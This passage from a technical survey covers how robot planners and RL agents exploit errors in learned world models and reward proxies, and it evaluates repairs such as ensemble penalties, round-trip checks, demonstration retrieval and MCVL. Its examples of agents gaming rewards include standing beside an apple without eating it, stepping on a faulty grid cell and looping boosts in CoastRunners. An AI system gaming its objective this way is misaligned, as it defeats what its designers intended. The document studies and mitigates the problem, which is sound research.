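The labels were also a proxy. The contractor gave higher rewards for being closer to an apple, so the best behaviour under a perfect copy of these labels was to stand next to an apple without eating it. The researchers noticed this and added a bonus for eating. Someone who followed the labelling instructions wouldn't have found the problem by searching against the reward model, because they would have given standing next to an apple a high reward.

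Recent work has kept parts of the idea. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST's slow, repeated optimization keeps the person waiting. In their method, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately causing some accidents, and then compares clips from these drives. This saves computation, but the person drives before there is a reward model, so the drives can't target its mistakes. Bakshi and Bose come closer to the original purpose by having the planner's own trajectories labelled. This helped more than any other remedy they tried, although their planner used the true simulator. None of these studies applies the method to a world model such as DINO-WM or V-JEPA 2.

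### Reading the curves

More search often helps, as it did for Zhang and Li on Push-T. The clearest sign that the search has begun to exploit errors is that the true outcome gets worse, but the engineer should check whether a perfect score would have prevented the drop. When Bakshi and Bose searched harder on Hopper using the true reward, the return dropped from 575 to 396, more than it did with the learned reward. Harder search made the robot fall over later in the episode, beyond the 20 steps that each plan covered, so the drop on Hopper isn't evidence against the reward model. On HalfCheetah, planning with the true reward raised the return from 884 to 980, so the drop with the learned reward is evidence against the model there.

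The curve should also cover search at least as strong as the robot will use. In the drawer experiment with human labels, a test limited to gentle search would have found no failures.

A nearly flat curve can hide large losses. On RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues found that success fell only from 57% to 52% as the model chose among more excerpts. But the larger pools contained a successful excerpt in 88% of tasks, and using the same cost on real images to choose an excerpt led to success in 80%. Gains can also offset losses. On Cube, CEM failed on 25 problems it had previously solved, but its success rate fell by only four points.

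A success curve can rise while serious failures also become more common. In the drawer training with Robometer, for example, successes and wrong-object failures increased together. The engineer therefore needs a separate curve for each kind of failure that matters, such as opening the wrong drawer or touching a person.

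## Repairs and what they achieve

Once tests have shown how a planner goes wrong, engineers can change its scoring method, its candidate plans, its world model or the way it learns from new experience. Most repairs that researchers have measured fix only one kind of error.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

A common repair lowers the score of plans whose outcomes the world model can't predict reliably. To find these plans, engineers train an *ensemble*, a group of world models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the method MOPO uses this disagreement to reduce the reward of every imagined step:

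$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is typically the largest standard deviation across the ensemble's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is.

MOPO and similar methods penalise each imagined step only after the model has generated it, so they can't steer away from an uncertain region several steps ahead. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the penalty into a short search. It takes several candidate actions from a policy, rolls each one forward, and picks the action with the highest total reward minus total disagreement. It uses this rule only to generate imagined experience for training. When the robot acts in the real environment, it adds the disagreement as a bonus instead, so that the robot collects data where predictions are uncertain and promising. Together, the penalty and the bonus raised performance by 16.9% on one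 set of simulated control tasks, 32.8% on a second set and 9.6% on tasks with camera images. The bonus would be risky near people, because it favours places where the model's predictions are unreliable.

A large enough penalty would keep every plan's penalized score at or below its true value, so the chosen plan would always be worth at least its score. *WOMBET* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for planners that penalize disagreement, but has to assume that the disagreement is at least as large as the world model's true error for every state and action.

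An ensemble can easily break that assumption. Write the prediction error of model $i$ as

$$e_i = b + d_i,$$

where $b$ is the error that all the models share and $d_i$ is the part peculiar to model $i$. The disagreement depends only on the $d_i$. If five models all predict that a car will stop ten metres too early, they agree perfectly and the penalty is zero. Training on the same data makes shared errors likely. When the recordings contain near misses but no crashes, every model in the ensemble can learn that near misses end safely. Averaging the predictions shrinks the $d_i$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Disagreement among value networks has the same blind spot, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* describes it as a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the error.

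The penalty can still help when the data are faulty. On the Wall task, where the stored positions are wrong, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among the released DINO-WM predictor and four retrained ones, which raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%. The penalty probably helped because many of the failing plans use actions outside the training range, where separately trained networks extrapolate differently even if they have learned the same wrong rule.

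Recent results on ensembles are mixed. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested several world models with the same planner in an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. An ensemble of three had a lower prediction error than a single learned model (0.90 compared with 1.47), but the robot collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble and 14% with the single model. The paper argues that model uncertainty is a poor signal of risk. A model can be certain that the robot will collide, and it can be uncertain about something harmless, such as how a curtain will move.

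Evers and colleagues planned from the same states with one dynamics network and one value network, and again with the average over four dynamics networks and two value networks. They found that averaging made the planner less able to exploit an error in any one network. But penalizing disagreement between the networks while the robot was acting did not improve results on four humanoid tasks.

A stronger penalty can also make a system look more reliable than it is. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which trained a policy for a four-legged robot on imagined experience, larger penalties narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward. The gap can close because the policy attempts less, so engineers need to check that the reward in simulation rises too.

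### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A planned action should match the movement that the world model predicts for it. If a plan tells the agent to move ten units to the right but the predicted images show a movement of five, the prediction is wrong, even if the last image looks perfect. The *round-trip check* of Tian and colleagues penalizes such mismatches. An *inverse-dynamics model*, a small network trained on recorded states and actions, estimates the action that would lead from one predicted state to the next.

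The estimate can't recover the individual actions, because the world models in the study predict one state for each block of five actions. Suppose a block has only two actions, and the agent moves 3 units and then 1. Moving 2 units twice leads to the same place. A network that receives only the start and end of the block can do no better than predict 2 and 2, so the correct plan gets a squared error of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The two actions sum to 4 in both cases, so their sum has no error.

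In general, for a block of $k$ planned actions $a_j$ and estimates $g_j$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_j (g_j-a_j)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_j g_j - \sum_j a_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j \big[(g_j-\bar{g})-(a_j-\bar{a})\big]^2$$

The bars mark averages over the block. The last term compares how the total is divided among the actions, which can't be determined from the two states. The term therefore penalizes good plans needlessly, so Tian and colleagues keep only the comparison of sums. On TwoRoom, their network predicted the sums with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while a network that predicted individual actions did no better than always predicting the average action.

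For a plan with $H$ blocks, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$m(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat{z}_t,\hat{z}_{t+1}) - S(a_t)\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde{C}(a) = \hat{C}(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_m}\,m(a).$$

$S(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$, $g$ is the network's estimate of that sum, and $\hat{C}$ is the original predicted cost. $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the cost and the mismatch across the current candidates. Their ratio puts the cost and the mismatch on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets how much the mismatch counts.

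The check only has to penalize a failing plan more than a working one, by enough to offset the failing plan's lower predicted cost. If a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a working one 0.3, the planner chooses the working plan as long as the failing plan's penalty is more than 0.2 larger. The table shows success rates without replanning, ordered by adversarial rate. The adversarial rate is the share of problems solved during the search for which the planner's final plan fails.

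| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
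| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

All seven planners with an adversarial rate of at least 14% improved with the check, five of them by a statistically significant amount. Five of the other six did worse, so engineers should measure the adversarial rate first and not add the check to planners with a low rate. The method assumes that the effects of actions within a block add up. The small gain on Reacher is consistent with this, because that task uses joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up.

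The check adds 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube, and training its network takes 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube. On Wall, it helps CEM almost as much as correcting the faulty positions in the data, where fine-tuning DINO-WM on the corrected positions raised CEM's success to 82%. This may be because the network learned from recorded images how far the agent moves for a given action, and the failing plans contain large actions whose predicted movements are too small.

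Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs during the search. On Wall, 85% carried over after 10 rounds of ordinary CEM, but only 44% did after 20 rounds. With the check, 80% still carried over after 20 rounds.

Replanning reduces the benefit of the check on some tasks. On Wall, the check raised the success rate of the robot's first plan from 54% to 66%, but with replanning the rate was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raised the success rate with replanning from 70% to 81%.

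*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) describes the method most similar to the round-trip check. It also estimates the actions from the predicted states and adds the mismatch to the planning cost, and it reports better planning across four world models and six tasks. ACID compares individual actions, which is equivalent to the round-trip check when the world model predicts a state after every action. For models that predict one state per block, Tian and colleagues tested ACID's target, but not the complete method, using the network from their own competing system. Success without replanning was 64% on Wall and 71% on Cube, higher than with CEM alone but lower than with sums. With replanning on Wall, comparing individual actions lowered success from 88% to 76%.

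Even with the check, more search can lower the success rate. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of CEM rounds on Wall to 60, success fell from 76% to 65%. The check adds the mismatch to the score, so a long search can find plans that exploit errors in the world model and the inverse-dynamics network at the same time.

Some prediction errors probably leave no mismatch. If the model predicts that a gripper will pick up a piece of fruit and the gripper misses, the arm may still move exactly as planned. The check also can't correct the objective, because a plan that brushes past a person can still match its own prediction.

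### Staying near demonstrations

Another repair keeps the planner close to recorded behaviour. Jia and colleagues do this with *DemoProp*, which searches demonstrations for excerpts in which the robot starts near its current position and ends near its position at the goal. The search ignores where the objects are. For Push-T, it searches 893,345 excerpts of 30 actions each.

The planner can use the excerpts in two main ways. In a *warm start*, excerpts replace 100 of CEM's first 300 random samples, and the search then continues as usual. In *averaging*, the robot executes the mean of the 30 closest excerpts without using the world model. The table gives the number of tasks solved, where the warm start uses DINO-WM as its world model.

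| Environment | Tasks | Main type of failure with CEM | Warm start | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96 | search | **80** | 44 |
| Wall | 64 | search | **59** | 3 |
| Metaworld | 168 | scoring | 100 | **127** |
| RoboCasa | 90 | scoring | 77 | **88** |

The warm start works where the score is sound but the search misses good plans. CEM alone solved 62 tasks on Push-T and 39 on Wall. Averaging fails on Wall because the excerpts go through the door at different times, so their average may hit the wall.

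On Metaworld, world models are bad at choosing even among good plans. Jia and colleagues used two of them, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, to choose from the same 30 excerpts that averaging uses. The robot solved 84 of the 168 tasks with DINO-WM's choices and 87 with JEPA-WM's, compared with 127 with the average. Choosing an excerpt at random would have solved about 45% of the tasks, or 76.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging can beat choosing. Suppose a plan is a single number, and its cost is the squared distance from the right value. Each excerpt is off by a shared amount $b$ plus its own random deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. A random excerpt then costs $b^2+\sigma^2$ on average, and the mean of $K$ excerpts costs

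$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Averaging 30 excerpts removes 97% of the loss due to their random deviations. Using a world model to pick one excerpt removes none of that loss if the model chooses no better than chance. An accurate model can do better than the average, because it can pick an excerpt whose deviation cancels the shared error $b$. CEM can also correct $b$ by continuing the search from the excerpts. Averaging is therefore better only when the model's scores are poor and the average of several good plans is still a good plan.

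The better method also changed when Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the predictors on Push-T. At full precision, the warm start with DINO-WM solved 86 of 96 new episodes and averaging solved 53. At 4 bits, the warm start solved 6, while averaging still solved 53 because it doesn't use the model.

They also wrote down a rule in advance for choosing between the warm start and averaging. It uses the warm start if the share of development tasks that CEM fails by scoring is smaller than the share that averaging fails. Over ten combinations of model and precision, the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 517 for always using the warm start and 530 for always averaging. However, engineers could have made the same choices by comparing success rates on the development tasks, although the type of failure explains why one method works better.

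DemoProp depends heavily on having the robot's goal position. Without it in the retrieval, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Most of DemoProp's advantage over the warm start came from placing the robot's hand correctly, and its lead in placing the object could be due to chance. On Metaworld, a policy trained on the demonstrations did as well as averaging. On RoboCasa, averaging solved 88 tasks, but so did using the single closest excerpt, so the result is not evidence for averaging in particular.

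Averaging also prevents the planner from responding to a predicted danger. If a person stands where nobody stood in the demonstrations, the average plan may lead into that person. Coverage control, which limits how far the final choice departs from a random one, likewise relies on the candidates being mostly safe.

### Retraining the scorer

Zhang and Li trained two new scorers, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidate plans better than the original distance did, but neither raised the planner's success rate. A better scorer should raise that rate if the planner often passes over a successful plan among its candidates.

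The PointMaze scorer estimates how many steps apart two states are, much like the costs that worked well on TwoRoom. It learned from pairs of recorded frames. On 96 sets of 64 candidates, it reduced the average regret from 2.64 to 1.33. Zhang and Li then used it in 48 planning episodes:

| Use of the scorer on PointMaze | Successes out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 33 |
| New scorer picks from the final candidates | 28 |
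| New scorer guides the whole search | 21 |
| Scorer trained on shuffled labels | 5 |

A likely reason is that the scorer and the success test measured different things. A ball that passes through the goal at high speed is several steps away from resting there, so a scorer that counts steps also accounts for speed. The regret on the fixed candidates also included speed, so the scorer could improve on that measure without improving on the success test, which checks only position. In 28 cases, the original planner succeeded and one of the two uses of the new scorer failed. In 25 of these, the new scorer's plan was closer to the goal when speed was included but no closer in position.

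The scorer may also have addressed the wrong problem, since nearly all of the original regret on PointMaze came from prediction errors rather than from the distance.

The Push-T scorer estimates how much of the target area the block will cover. Success in this experiment required 95% coverage at some point, and no candidate in the training scenes reached it. A perfect scorer could only have raised the average coverage score from 0.229 to 0.357. On new scenes, the trained scorer achieved about half the possible improvement. When the planner used it in 48 episodes and replanned after every action, the coverage score rose by 0.028, but still no episode succeeded.

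Jia and colleagues found a similar result on Push-T. They trained scorers on executed candidates, but none chose better candidates than the original cost function did. When CEM failed, its candidates seldom included a successful one, so a new scorer had little room to improve the choice.

Changing a score can still help, as it did with the step estimates on TwoRoom and the re-rendered reward on the drawer task. In both cases, good behaviour was available, but the original score led the planner away from it.

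### Correcting the world model

Another approach is to remove the prediction errors that the planner exploits. Training on executed failures can do this, as CureWM showed, but collecting them may be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined clips looks more physically realistic. They can judge this without knowing how to operate the robot.

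People comparing a world model's predictions have to be asked which is more realistic. Suppose the model imagines one route that reaches the goal of a maze in 3 steps by passing through a wall, and another that goes round the wall in 7 steps. Someone asked which route is better may choose the first and so reinforce the error, but should choose the second if asked which is more realistic.

The answers train the world model directly. Let $\ell(\tau)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the state changes in clip $\tau$, added up over all steps. The method treats the probability that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as

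$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\tau)-\ell(\tau'))}}.$$

Training then adjusts the model until it assigns higher probability to the clips that people call realistic. Each answer contains little information, though. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed around a million answers to match the accuracy of training on 1,000 recorded state changes.

RENEW uses the answers more efficiently by starting from a trained model and asking about situations where an ensemble disagrees. The next table shows the share of state changes the model predicted correctly in simulated mazes. Both repaired versions used 1,600 answers.

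| Maze size | Before the repair | Clips from random situations | Clips from uncertain situations (RENEW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, training on clips from random situations made the original model worse, while RENEW, which chooses the situations, improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random clips can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

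An accuracy of 94.9% is still low for planning. If errors were independent, a 20-step route would be correct at every step about 35% of the time, compared with 8% before the repair. A planner could do worse, because it searches for routes that look good because of the errors. The experiments measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, not whether a planner succeeded more often.

In these experiments, a program with access to the true state changes gave the answers rather than a person, and it could detect errors that a person would miss. For example, a video of a robot lifting a cup looks realistic even if the planned grip was too weak to hold it. RENEW also shares the weakness of ensemble penalties, since it rarely asks about an error on which all the models agree.

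*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) changes how the world model is trained instead of asking people. It adds comparisons between the actions in the data and alternative actions, so the model learns how actions affect outcomes. With the same planner, this improved results for LeWorldModel and for SMWM, which already uses inverse dynamics in training. It also substantially reduced the error of executed plans across the tested environments. These results fit the earlier argument about models that ignore actions.

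### Rejecting harmful updates

A system that keeps learning after deployment can also acquire new errors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, that is meant to block experiences that would teach an agent to hack its reward. In the paper's example, an agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom of the grid gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner returns to that cell repeatedly, pushing the box down.

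MCVL first trains the agent on data without hacking. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the system makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, but includes the new experience in only one copy's data. The system then runs both policies and scores them with its current reward model and value function, which it keeps fixed during the comparison. If learning from the experience lowers the score, the system discards the experience. In the example, the copy that learns from the 5 points starts to push the box down, and the reward model still rates that as bad.

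This trial training needs more than one update, because after a single update the two policies are nearly identical and the system can't tell a harmful experience from a useful one.

Let $J_+$ and $J_0$ be the true returns of the policies trained with and without the new experience, and let $\hat{J}_+$ and $\hat{J}_0$ be their estimated returns. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then accepting the experience implies

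$$J_+ \ge \hat{J}_+ - \varepsilon \ge \hat{J}_0 - \varepsilon \ge J_0 - 2\varepsilon.$$

The loss from accepting one experience rather than ignoring it is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, though these losses could still add up over many accepted experiences. The estimate has the same form as the TD-MPC score, so an overrated final state can also make this check wrong.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In all seven tasks, the MCVL agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the fault. But in five of them, an agent that kept its original reward model fixed did equally well without MCVL's check. The check helped where the original reward model contained errors.

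Opryshko and colleagues also considered the simpler remedy of penalizing departures from a safe initial policy. In one grid world, no penalty weight in any of ten runs ranked the best policy above both the initial policy and the reward-hacking one, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented improvement on the initial policy.

Checking experiences in this way made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The check also needs a trustworthy model of the environment. In a task where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Most experiments used the true dynamics for scoring, though a learned model also worked in the box task. The researchers did not test MCVL with a planner that searches through a latent world model.

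MCVL also can't correct a reward model that already values the wrong behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model learns from the original data that boosts are good, experiences that lead to more boosts will pass the check.
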